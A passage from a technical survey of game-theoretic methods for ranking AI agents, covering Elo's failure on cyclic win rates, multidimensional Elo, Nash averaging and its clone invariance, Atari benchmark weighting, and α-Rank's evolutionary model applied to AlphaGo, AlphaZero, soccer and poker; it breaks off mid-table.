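AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a policy network, which suggests moves, with a value network, which estimates who is winning. Its developers also tested reduced variants. One that used the value network won 70% of its games against one that used the policy network. The policy-network variant won every game against Zen, a rival Go program, and Zen in turn won 60% of its games against the value-network variant. In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues used this cycle to compare Elo with their extension of it, multidimensional Elo. They applied both to the results of eight programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo.

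| Match-up | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network vs policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network vs Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen vs value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups. No set of ratings could get all three right, because the first program would have to be rated above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

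### When Elo is exact

The problem is easiest to see in log-odds. If a program wins 70% of its games, its log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even match has log-odds of 0, and swapping the two sides flips the sign. Under Elo, the log-odds of a match are just the difference between two ratings, up to a constant factor. Around any loop of three agents those differences cancel, so Elo can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if every three agents i, j and k satisfy

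ln(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + ln(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + ln(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that i beats j. A cycle always fails this test, because all three terms are positive.

Elo can also mispredict results when the agents have a clear order of strength. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings for these three agents give A only a 78% chance against C. If the pool contains ten copies of B, the forecast drops to about 63%, because the ratings are then fitted mostly to the close games against B.

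The first section split a payoff table into a transitive part, made of differences between the agents' averages, and a cyclic remainder. The same split works on log-odds. A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the table below uses 99% for the policy network's win rate against Zen. The row averages are 1.25 for the policy network, 0.15 for the value network and −1.40 for Zen.

| Match-up | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
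|---|---|---|---|
| Value network vs policy network | 0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| Policy network vs Zen | 4.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| Zen vs value network | 0.41 | −1.54 | 1.95 |

If the win rates came from Elo ratings, the row averages would recover those ratings and the cyclic part would be zero. Here the cyclic part is large, and using the transitive part alone gives the same two wrong favourites as Elo.

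### Adding the cycle back

Multidimensional Elo keeps the ratings and adds a term for the cyclic part. In its simplest form, mElo₂, each agent i has a rating rᵢ and two further numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ:

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each agent's two extra numbers can be drawn as an arrow from a common centre. The added term is the area of the parallelogram spanned by two agents' arrows, positive if the second arrow lies anticlockwise from the first and negative if clockwise. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle therefore produce Rock-Paper-Scissors. For the Go programs, arrows of length 1.5 at 120° to one another give 1.5 × 1.5 × sin 120° = 1.95 for each match-up, which is the missing cyclic part. More complicated cycles need more pairs of numbers, and mElo₂ₖ has k pairs per agent.

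As in ordinary Elo, each game updates the numbers, with smaller steps for the arrows than for the ratings.

Across all eight programs, mElo₂ reduced the total error in the predicted win rates, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, from Elo's 0.85 to 0.35. Part of that improvement is automatic, because mElo₂ has 24 parameters to fit only 28 pairs of programs, while Elo has eight. A test on match-ups left out of the fitting would be more convincing.

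### The Nash average

Multidimensional Elo predicts results, but the arrows don't put the agents in order. The method is also open to manipulation by adding copies of agents, as Lanctot and colleagues point out. For ranking, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which works as follows:

1. Convert the win rates into a table A of log-odds.
2. Treat the table as a two-player zero-sum game, as in the first section, but with log-odds as the payoffs. Find the Nash equilibrium p*. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is the most evenly spread.
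3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture: nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ p*ⱼ.

Step 2 always gives a single answer. In a two-player zero-sum game, a blend of two different equilibrium mixtures is also an equilibrium mixture, and its entropy is higher than the average of their entropies. Two different mixtures therefore can't tie for the highest entropy, since their blend would have higher entropy than either.

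Both players choose from the same table, so the value of the game is zero. No agent can have a positive rating, and every agent with weight in the equilibrium has a rating of zero. In the first section's table of four invented agents, A, B and C tie at 0 and D gets −0.93. If a table has no cyclic part, the strongest agent gets all the weight, and every other agent's rating shows how far it trails the strongest.

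The three Go programs also tie at zero. This is reasonable, since each loses to one of the others, but it does not help someone choose between them. The equilibrium weights do not settle the choice either, because they depend on the win rate assigned to the policy network's unbeaten record against Zen. At 99%, the value network gets 79% of the weight, Zen 14% and the policy network 7%. At 99.9%, which fits the record equally well, the shares are 85%, 10% and 5%, and the ratings are still zero.

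### Adding a copy

The main attraction of Nash averaging is how it treats clones. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, or about 99% of the time. All three averages are zero. They then add a second copy of C to the table. A now beats one opponent and loses to two, so its average is (4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15, counting zero for its match against itself. B beats two opponents and loses to one.

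| Agent | Plain average, one C | Plain average, two Cs | Nash average, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.15 | 0 |
| C (each copy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two copies of C, the plain average makes B look best. The Nash equilibrium changes from 1/3 each to 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for each copy of C, and every rating stays at zero.

The proof uses the fact that a mixture is an equilibrium exactly when no agent has a positive payoff against it. Every agent gets the same result against C as against its copy, so any equilibrium of the original table remains one however the two split C's original weight. Conversely, adding their weights turns any equilibrium of the larger table into one of the original. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy then divides C's weight evenly between them.

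This argument is complete if the original table has only one equilibrium, as it does here. If there are several, adding a copy of an agent can change which equilibrium has the highest entropy. Suppose X and Y are evenly matched and both beat Z, X with log-odds of 1 and Y with log-odds of 2. Every mixture of X and Y is then an equilibrium. The highest-entropy mixture gives X and Y half the weight each, so Z's rating is −1.5. If a copy of X is added, the highest-entropy mixture gives X, its copy and Y a third each. X and its copy then have two thirds of the weight together, and Z's rating rises to −1.33. The 2018 proof does not cover this case. The gap is small because X and Y still tie for first, and different agents seldom finish exactly level over many games.

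The restriction to two-player zero-sum games is more serious, because in other games a blend of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the consequences with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The third, in which each driver swerves with probability 11/12, has the highest entropy. If "straight" is listed twice, the driver who goes straight in the first two equilibria can choose between the copies at random, which raises the entropy from 0 to 0.693. The third reaches only 0.689, so the highest-entropy rule no longer selects it. *Deviation Ratings* notes that an earlier extension of Nash averaging to many players doesn't guarantee clone invariance either. A later section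 covers newer methods for such games.

### A small change in the data

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, a tiny change in one win rate can reorder the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by combining two tables of log-odds. In the cyclic table C, agent 1 beats agent 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, all by 1. In the transitive table T, agent 1 beats 2 by 1, 2 beats 3 by 1, and 1 beats 3 by 2. In the combined table C + εT, agent 1 beats 2 by 1 + ε, 2 beats 3 by 1 + ε, and 3 beats 1 by 1 − 2ε. Agent 3's advantage over agent 1 shrinks as ε grows and disappears at ε = 1/2.

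| ε | 3's log-odds against 1 | Equilibrium weights of 1, 2, 3 | Nash averages of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 5/12, 1/6, 5/12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | −0.02 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

Between the last two rows, agent 3's chance of beating agent 1 falls from 50% to 49.5%. Agent 1 now beats both other agents, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on agent 1. Agent 2 drops from a tie for first place to a distant last, because the equilibrium no longer includes agent 3, the only opponent it beats. After 10,000 games between agents 1 and 3, the standard error of the win rate would still be half a percentage point, as large as the drop that changed the ranking.

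The paper does prove a weaker form of stability. If every log-odds estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, no opponent can gain more than 0.02 against the estimated equilibrium in the true game. This guarantee is useful for finding a mixture of agents that is hard to beat. It doesn't keep the ratings stable, since two mixtures can be almost equally hard to beat and still give agent 2 very different scores. Smoothed versions of equilibrium change more gradually, but they aren't clone-invariant.

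### Humans and agents on Atari

Nash averaging can also compare agents that never meet, as long as they attempt the same tasks. It uses a two-player game in which one player chooses a mixture of agents to maximize the score and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to minimize it. Each agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the Arcade Learning Environment, a reinforcement learning benchmark made up of Atari 2600 games. They took published scores for 20 agents, including human players and a random player, on 54 games and rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Several programs had a higher plain average than the humans, but under Nash averaging the humans tied for first with four programs, at 0.354.

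Only five of the 54 games had any weight: Double Dunk (32%), Centipede (29%), Private Eye (21%), Asterix (13%) and Montezuma's Revenge (5%). The paper concluded that programs had looked superhuman because the benchmark had too many games that suited them and too few that tested specifically human skills.

The exact tie shows that no program beat the humans on the selection of games least favourable to the agents as a group. Any agents that share the equilibrium must tie, so this doesn't imply that humans and programs were about equally good at Atari. The calculation also used a standard linear-programming solver, which finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy.

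Atari agents have since improved a great deal. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score, (agent − random)/(human − random), which is 100% for an agent that matches the human baseline. Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to exceed 100% on all 57 games of the standard set. If it were in the table, humans could no longer tie for first, because Agent57 outscores the human baseline on every game and would rate higher under any weighting of the games.

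That baseline is modest, however, as it comes from people who, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had two hours of play. Agent57 beat the human world record on 18 games, and *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) raised the count to 24 with a hundredth of the training experience. Its comparison includes three of the games that mattered in 2018. In Double Dunk, all three leading agents it lists beat the record. In Asterix, the best agent scored 999,999 against a record of 1,000,000, and in Private Eye, the best score was 100,799 against a record of 101,800.

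Current research focuses more on how agents learn. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used the 57 Atari games to train a neural network that replaces the handwritten learning rule, then tested the learned rule on other games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) concentrates on ten games where progress has been slow. Its agent, Wayfarer, discovers its own multi-step skills, such as crossing a room. Wayfarer has the best results on these ten games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. Its largest gains are in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, both of which had positive weight in the 2018 equilibrium.

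### How much depends on the choice of agents

Lanctot and colleagues reran Nash averaging on Atari with eight programs and 54 games. Four programs tied for first: Rainbow, A3C, a distributional version of the standard DQN agent, and a "dueling" version. Four games had all the weight. When the researchers added human scores and a random player, the humans replaced the dueling agent in the tie, and three of the four games changed.

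| | Games with weight | Tied for first |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | Rainbow, A3C, distributional DQN, dueling DQN |
| With humans and a random player | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% | Rainbow, A3C, distributional DQN, humans |

By contrast, all nine voting methods that they tried put Rainbow first among the eight programs.

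Balduzzi and colleagues had acknowledged that the ratings can reflect only the differences present in the data. If every agent in the table finds two games equally hard, the method can't distinguish the games, even if one tests a skill that a future agent will have. Clone invariance keeps the ratings unchanged only when the added agent is a copy of an existing one, so it doesn't cover adding humans, who are not a copy of any program.

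Rescaling makes the results depend even more on the choice of agents. A new agent with the highest or lowest score on a game changes the 0-to-1 scale for all the others. But leaving the scores as they are would be worse, because the equilibrium would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000.

### Whether a copied task should count

Nash averaging ignores copied agents and, more controversially, copied tasks. The appendix to the 2018 paper gives an example with three agents and three tasks, then adds task 3b, a minor variant of task 3.

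| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Task 3b | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

Under the plain average, A falls from first to last and C rises from last to first. The Nash equilibrium puts 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3, which gives A and C 85.06 each and B 85.00. Task 3b gets no weight, so adding it does not change these scores.

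Balduzzi and colleagues argue that plain averages let whoever assembles a benchmark favour particular agents, deliberately or not, through the choice of tasks. If duplicate tasks don't affect the ranking, evaluators can include every task they have without arguing about which ones overlap. *Deviation Ratings* makes the same case for language models, which must answer a wide variety of prompts that may test overlapping skills.

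Lanctot and colleagues object that a method that ignores copies does not let the evaluator give one task more weight than another. A company whose customers mostly ask for help with spreadsheets might reasonably want spreadsheet tasks to dominate its test, but adding copies of them would have no effect under Nash averaging. The 2018 paper concedes that its method takes control away from the user, "for good or ill".

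The critics also found that no two of the 54 Atari games produced the same ranking of the eight programs. This is only weak evidence that duplicates are rare in practice. Eight programs can finish in 40,320 different orders, so even two very similar games would often put a close pair in different orders.

The objection is strongest when a benchmark's designers chose its tasks to reflect how people will use the agents, because the number of tasks of each kind then gives information about that use. It is weaker when the benchmark grew without a plan, because the number of similar tasks may show only which ones were easy to write.

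Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a voting method from the 1960s in which the agents are candidates and each task is a voter. The method solves a zero-sum game in which each player picks an agent and the payoff is the vote margin, the number of tasks that favour the first agent minus the number that favour the second. Copies of an agent don't affect the outcome for the rest, but every task counts, so a second copy of a task adds a second vote. Nash averaging between agents is the same calculation with log-odds in place of vote margins, and *Deviation Ratings* describes it as a rediscovery of the older method.

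## α-Rank applied to AlphaZero, simulated soccer and poker

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed in 2019, can rank agents in games with any number of players and any payoffs. Nash averaging is limited to two-player zero-sum games, so it can't rank agents in three-player poker or in most negotiations. α-Rank models populations whose members copy more successful strategies, rather than looking for an equilibrium, and scores each strategy profile by the share of time the populations spend on it in the long run.

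### Copying and takeover

Every player in the game has its own population of m individuals, each of whom plays a single strategy. At each step the model draws one individual at random from every population, and they play one another. It then picks two members of the same population. If the first plays strategy τ and the second plays σ, the first copies the second with probability

P(τ → σ) = 1 / (1 + e^(α × [f(τ) − f(σ)]))

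where f is a strategy's expected payoff against the other populations. The number α, the ranking intensity, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At α = 0, copying is a coin toss. With α = 0.1 and a payoff difference of 2, an individual copies the better strategy with probability 55% and the worse one with probability 45%. When α is very large, individuals almost always copy a better strategy and almost never copy a worse one.

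Individuals occasionally mutate, switching to a random strategy. α-Rank assumes that mutations are so rare that a mutant's strategy either takes over its population or disappears before the next mutation occurs in any population. At most one population is therefore mixed at any time, and it contains only two strategies. Once the mutant's strategy has taken over or disappeared, each population plays a single strategy, so one strategy profile describes the whole system.

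The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over. Suppose the mutant earns Δ more than the residents. However many mutants there are, the chance that their number falls by one is e^(−αΔ) times the chance that it rises by one. The number of mutants therefore follows a lopsided random walk that ends at 0 or m, and the standard formula for such walks gives

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(m−1)αΔ)) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

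If Δ is zero, every term in the sum is 1 and ρ is 1/m.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, both players choose from the same strategies under the same rules, so one population is enough, and mutants and residents earn what they would score against each other. A Paper mutant among Rocks earns 1 while the Rocks earn −1, so Δ = 2. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the mutant's chance of taking over the population is ρ = (1 − e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−10)), or about 0.18, nine times the neutral value of 1/50. It still fails more than four times out of five, because it starts alone and can disappear by copying a single Rock. A Rock mutant among Papers takes over about once in 100,000 attempts.

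### From takeovers to scores

The fixation probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its states are the strategy profiles, and one step is one mutation. If the players have N alternatives to their current strategies between them, each is equally likely to be the mutant. The transition matrix C therefore has these entries:

- ρ/N for a move between profiles that differ in one player's strategy,
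- 0 for a move between profiles that differ in more than one,
- on the diagonal, whatever makes the row add up to 1.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, N is 2, so a population of all Rock becomes all Paper with probability 0.18/2, or 9%. Otherwise, it nearly always stays all Rock.

Every fixation probability is positive, so the chain can get from any profile to any other. It therefore has exactly one stationary distribution π, which solves π = πC and gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each profile. α-Rank sorts the profiles by these shares. PageRank similarly scores web pages by the stationary distribution of a Markov chain whose transitions follow links between pages rather than takeovers.

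Most entries of the matrix are zero. In a game with six players and four strategies each, a profile can change into only 18 of the other 4,095. The time needed to compute π grows at most with the cube of the number of profiles, and a later section covers the dispute over how much computation is actually needed.

### The response graph

As α grows, a mutant becomes almost certain to take over if it earns more than the residents and almost certain to fail if it earns less. A mutant that earns the same takes over with probability 1/m at any α. In the limit, only the direction of each payoff difference matters. The response graph records these directions, with a node for each profile and an arrow from one profile to another if a single player can make the change without lowering its own payoff. A sink component is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow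 leading out of the set.

With a single population, the nodes are agents and the arrows run from loser to winner. Among the four invented agents of the first section, D loses to everyone, so arrows lead from D to A, B and C but none lead back. The other three form the cycle A → C → B → A, which is the sink component. Each loses to exactly one other, so each lasts equally long before a mutant replaces it. α-Rank therefore gives A, B and C a third each and D nothing. The Nash equilibrium also gives D nothing, but it weights A, B and C 20/40/40.

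Omidshafiei and colleagues call the random walk inside a sink component a Markov-Conley chain, partly after the mathematician Charles Conley. In this walk, all improving moves are equally likely, and moves between equal payoffs are less likely. They prove that α-Rank's chain approaches this walk as α goes to infinity.

At infinite α, however, a game with several sink components has no unique ranking. The concert game from the first section has two sinks, one where both friends choose Bach and one where both choose Stravinsky. Once the populations reach either sink, no mutant can take over, so the outcome depends on where they start. α-Rank avoids this by keeping α large but finite, which leaves a tiny chance of escape, and the populations then spend half their time at each concert in the long run.

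Because of that tiny chance, payoff sizes can still affect how sinks rank against each other, even though they stop mattering inside one. Suppose both friends prefer Bach, and each gets 2 if they meet there, 1 if they meet at Stravinsky and nothing otherwise. When the two players' payoffs are always equal, the time spent on a profile with payoff u is proportional to e^((m−1)αu). With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the populations spend over 99% of their time at Bach, and the share approaches 100% as α grows. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes an alternative that sets α to infinity and adds a small perturbation to keep the chain connected. If the perturbation gives every losing move the same small probability, the populations spend half their time at Bach and half at Stravinsky. The two ways of taking the limit can therefore produce different rankings.

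### Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend choosing α by starting from a small value and raising it exponentially until the ranking settles. They illustrate the effect of α with a biased version of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Paper's win over Rock is worth 0.5, Rock's over Scissors 1 and Scissors' over Paper 0.1, and the loser loses the same amount. The Nash equilibrium is 1/16 Rock, 5/8 Paper and 5/16 Scissors. For these payoffs and m = 50, the stationary distribution is as follows.

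| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.9% | 38.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.1 | 21.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 66.8% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 36.6% | 31.7% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Nash equilibrium | 6.3% | 62.5% | 31.3% |

At very low α, takeovers depend mostly on chance. At intermediate α, Paper ranks highest because it loses only to Scissors, and only narrowly. At α = 1, a Scissors mutant takes over a population of Papers 18% of the time, while Paper replaces Rock 63% of the time and Rock replaces Scissors 86% of the time. By α = 100, all three takeovers are practically certain and the strategies tie in the ranking.

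The table also shows how the recommended procedure can mislead. Between α = 0.1 and α = 1, the order stays the same and no score moves by more than about three points. An analyst who stopped there would rank Paper far ahead, although α-Rank is meant to report a three-way tie. The closest match-up in the table determines how large α has to be, and researchers measure close match-ups least reliably.

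### Describing or prescribing

Omidshafiei and colleagues defend the tie by arguing that α-Rank is descriptive, whereas a Nash equilibrium prescribes how rational players should act against rational opponents. An α-Rank score reflects how well a strategy resists invasion, and in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, rare mutants can repeatedly displace any of the three strategies.

One objection is that a win rate of 51% then counts as much as one of 100%. Someone picking an agent for a tournament would want to know that Paper's one defeat is narrow. The defence answers this only if the description is accurate, which depends on the evolutionary process one has in mind. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, recall a classical result that in zero-sum games the time average of the replicator dynamics approaches a Nash equilibrium. A population that follows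 those dynamics in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors therefore averages 5/8 Paper, not 1/3. The equal thirds describe a population in which mutations are vanishingly rare and everyone copies even the slightest improvement.

### Do evolving populations follow the graph?

α-Rank could still be right about which strategies persist, if not about how much. Omidshafiei and colleagues linked their model to the replicator dynamics in two ways. The simpler link concerns a very large population with only two strategies in it. If x is the share of mutants, then on average

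dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh(αΔ/2)

whereas the replicator dynamics give x(1 − x) × Δ. The two always move in the same direction, at different speeds.

α-Rank is also linked to the replicator dynamics of mixed populations. An attractor of these dynamics is a set of population states that draws in all nearby states and contains no smaller set that does so. Attractors are hard to find because populations may circle or move chaotically, so α-Rank substitutes sink components, which are easy to find by following arrows. The 2019 paper proved that certain stable long-run regions of the replicator dynamics each contain at least one sink component, but it did not prove that every game has such regions.

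Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, pointed out that α-Rank's validity depends on this substitution. They justified it by proving that long-run regions always exist, where a region is a set of states that small errors can't push the populations out of. Each region contains a sink component and every mixture that uses only that component's profiles. They also conjectured that regions and sink components match one to one.

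In two-player zero-sum games the match is exact. Biggar and Shames (2023) showed that such a game has one sink component and one attractor, and that the attractor consists of the mixtures of the component's profiles. With a single population, results between members of the sink component cancel out and every member beats every outsider, so the members' combined share always grows. This is why D's share kept shrinking in the first section's replicator table. Changing the sizes of the payoffs doesn't affect this result as long as no win becomes a loss.

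The attractor can nevertheless include strategies that die out. Suppose D improves just enough to win 51% of its games against A, and nothing else changes. The new arrow from A to D brings D into the sink component, and α-Rank's scores in the limit become 20% for A, 40% for B, 30% for C and 10% for D. The Nash equilibrium still excludes D, and under the replicator dynamics D still disappears from any population that starts with some of each agent. Biggar and Shames attribute the mismatch to the uneven speed of convergence. In a population that is almost entirely A, for example, D spreads for a while before B and C recover and drive it out. The attractor has to include strategies that spread only temporarily, but α-Rank gives every strategy in the attractor a permanent score.

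The conjecture is false outside zero-sum games. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) treats a game as a map from starting populations to probabilities of ending in each sink component. It suggested using its simulations to look for a counterexample to the conjecture, which was then still open. Biggar and Papadimitriou found counterexamples for two players and for three or more in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025).

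The core of their three-player example is a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets a point if an odd number of players choose 1. Start with everyone at 0. If players change one at a time, the first to switch earns the point for all three, and then nobody wants to move. The response graph therefore has no path from all-0 to all-1. The replicator dynamics change all three populations at once. If each contains the same small share w of 1s, then

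dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

which is never negative. The share rises towards one half, and from there the slightest upward nudge sends it on to all-1. In the full example, further strategies put all-0 in one sink component and all-1 in another. Any attractor that contains the first profile must also contain the second, so two sinks share a single attractor. α-Rank would treat them as two separate long-run outcomes.

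Biggar and Papadimitriou call a profile like all-0 a local source, because every player gains by leaving it in some part of the game, even though the sink component has no exit. They also gave a test that rules out such problems in two-player games. The test applies to each two-by-two block of the payoff table in which exactly three of the four profiles belong to the sink component. The component is safe if, in every such block, the players' combined gain from moving away from the corner opposite the profile outside the component is never positive. All two-player zero-sum games pass this test.

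Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that a sink component that is a simple cycle always corresponds to an attractor, whatever the payoff sizes. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, studied a wider family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamics. They confirmed that no stable set can have an arrow leading out of the pure profiles it contains, and that the arrows alone determine stability when those profiles form a complete smaller game. But they also built a three-player game in which populations drift away from a set with no outgoing arrows. In such cases stability depends on the payoffs themselves, and they give a payoff condition that guarantees it for any number of players. Nobody yet knows whether every unstable sink component contains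 a local source of some kind.

α-Rank's link to the replicator dynamics is weakest in the many-player and general-sum games that motivated the method. The link is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where a Nash equilibrium is also easy to compute, so α-Rank is less needed.

### A second copy of Rock

Omidshafiei and colleagues criticise Elo because duplicates of weak agents can inflate a rating. They don't test α-Rank for the same fault, but one can do so with a short calculation. If ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors gains an exact copy of Rock and α is very large, each step has three possible mutants, and every winning mutant takes over.

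- A population of either Rock gives way only to Paper, with probability 1/3 per step.
- A population of Papers gives way only to Scissors, with probability 1/3.
- A population of Scissors gives way to either Rock, with probability 2/3.

The population may also drift from one Rock to the other, but this doesn't affect how soon it switches to Paper. On average, the population therefore spends three steps as Rock, three as Paper and one and a half as Scissors before the cycle repeats. Dividing each number by the total of 7.5 steps gives the scores.

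| | One Rock | Two Rocks | Ten Rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1/3 | 2/5 | 10/21 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/21 |
| Each Rock | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/21 |

Paper now ranks first, although no agent has changed, so α-Rank is not clone-invariant. Some loss for the Rocks is unavoidable because copies divide the original's share. The change in the order of Paper and Scissors is more serious. Scissors falls because two agents now beat it and so replace it twice as fast. Under Nash averaging, all the agents would stay tied at zero.

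Near-copies are an even bigger problem. If the second Rock beats the first in 51% of their games, perhaps only by chance, the population switches from the first Rock to the second as readily as it switches to Paper. The scores become 40% for Paper, 30% for the second Rock, 20% for Scissors and 10% for the first Rock, so two practically identical agents finish second and last.

Cloning an agent outside the sink component, such as D in its original form, leaves the scores unchanged at large α, because the Markov chain already spends no time on that agent. α-Rank therefore avoids the specific fault that the α-Rank paper identifies in Elo, and is vulnerable only to copies of agents strong enough to be in the sink component.

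### The 2019 data sets

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to existing results from Go, chess, simulated soccer and poker. For the first three, they used a single population with the agents as its strategies. In poker, each player had a separate population, so α-Rank scored strategy profiles, which contain one strategy per player.

| Data set | Entries ranked | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
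| AlphaGo variants | 7 agents | 1.00 |
| AlphaZero at chess | 56 agents | 0.39, 0.22, 0.19, 0.14, 0.05 |
| Soccer, two against two | 10 agents | 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07, 0.04 |
| Kuhn poker, three players | 64 profiles | 0.22, 0.14, 0.12, 0.09, 0.08 |
| Kuhn poker, four players | 256 profiles | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07, 0.06, 0.06 |
| Leduc poker, two players | 9 profiles | 1.00 |

The seven AlphaGo programs used different combinations of a policy network, a value network and rollouts, which are quick simulated games. The version with all three received the entire score. The cycle described in the previous section doesn't appear here because it included the rival program Zen, which was not in this data set. An earlier analysis of the same seven programs had reached similar conclusions, but it needed 35 plots because each can show only three agents. The 56 chess agents would have required 27,720.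 α-Rank replaces all those plots with one list, but here the other six programs all scored zero, so the list doesn't show which of them came second. A Nash average would have ranked them by how heavily each lost to the winner.

AlphaZero learns chess and other board games entirely by playing itself. The 56 agents were snapshots of its neural network saved during one training run. The last snapshot, taken at 99.4% of training, ranked first with an α-Rank score of 0.39. The snapshot from 93.9% came second with 0.22, ahead of the one from 98.7%, and the snapshot from 86.4% came fifth, above several later ones. Omidshafiei and colleagues repeated the ranking for each stage of the run, using only the snapshots saved so far, and compared the results with the highest-entropy Nash equilibrium. Both methods put their weight on recent snapshots, and both sometimes gave weight again to an older snapshot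 that had lost it.

This may mean that training made the network forget how to handle some older versions of itself. The clone calculation suggests another explanation. Successive snapshots are near-copies, so their scores can depend on how often the researchers saved the network and on which of two almost equal versions won slightly more games. A later section discusses how many games it takes to settle such match-ups.

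The ten soccer agents came from a study of simulated two-a-side matches and differed in their learning algorithms and network designs. Six had positive α-Rank scores. The top three, C, A and B, were also the strongest in the original study, and the other three were G, J and F. The data contain many cycles, so a method that allows for them is a sensible choice. But a positive score shows only that an agent belongs to the sink component, and a single win by 51% can be enough for that, as in the example of D above.

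Kuhn poker is a small game in which each player puts in one chip, gets one card and has one more chip to bet. Each player could choose among four policies from successive rounds of fictitious play, numbered from 0, which plays at random, to 3. The profile in which everyone uses the latest policy ranked second of 64 with three players and fifth of 256 with four. The best three-player profile was (2, 3, 3), where the first player uses the policy from an earlier round. With four players, the top five profiles are within about two percentage points of one another, so it is hard to pick a clear winner. A player also cannot choose a policy directly from a ranking of profiles, because the player controls only one entry in each profile.

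In Leduc poker, the agents came from the first three rounds of PSRO. α-Rank gave the entire score to the profile (0, 0), which agreed with an earlier analysis that had needed human judgement to choose among equilibria. This result is odd if the policies are numbered in order of training, as they are in Kuhn poker. PSRO trains each new policy to beat the existing ones, so at least one player should gain by switching from policy 0 to policy 1, and (0, 0) should have an arrow leading out of it. Either the policies are numbered differently, or the first rounds of training failed to improve on the starting policies. α-Rank's scores can't distinguish these explanations because they show only which profile won.

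## Training with α-Rank and correlated equilibria in games of several players

Outside two-player zero-sum games, PSRO is harder to use with a solver that looks for a Nash equilibrium. Double oracle's stopping argument still holds, but an equilibrium of the payoff table may be hard to compute each round, and the solver may have to choose among several. In the concert game from the first section, policies trained for the Bach equilibrium earn nothing with a partner trained for the Stravinsky one. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's part of any equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the opponent's part of any other.

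Two groups at DeepMind proposed replacements for the Nash solver. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei et al., 2019) used α-Rank, which gives a single answer in any game. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller et al., 2021) used correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players.

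### A strategy that best responses never find

Muller and colleagues use a symmetric zero-sum game of five strategies to show that changing only the solver is not enough. The game's payoffs include a large number and a tiny one, set here to 10 and 0.01. Each cell shows the row strategy's payoff.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
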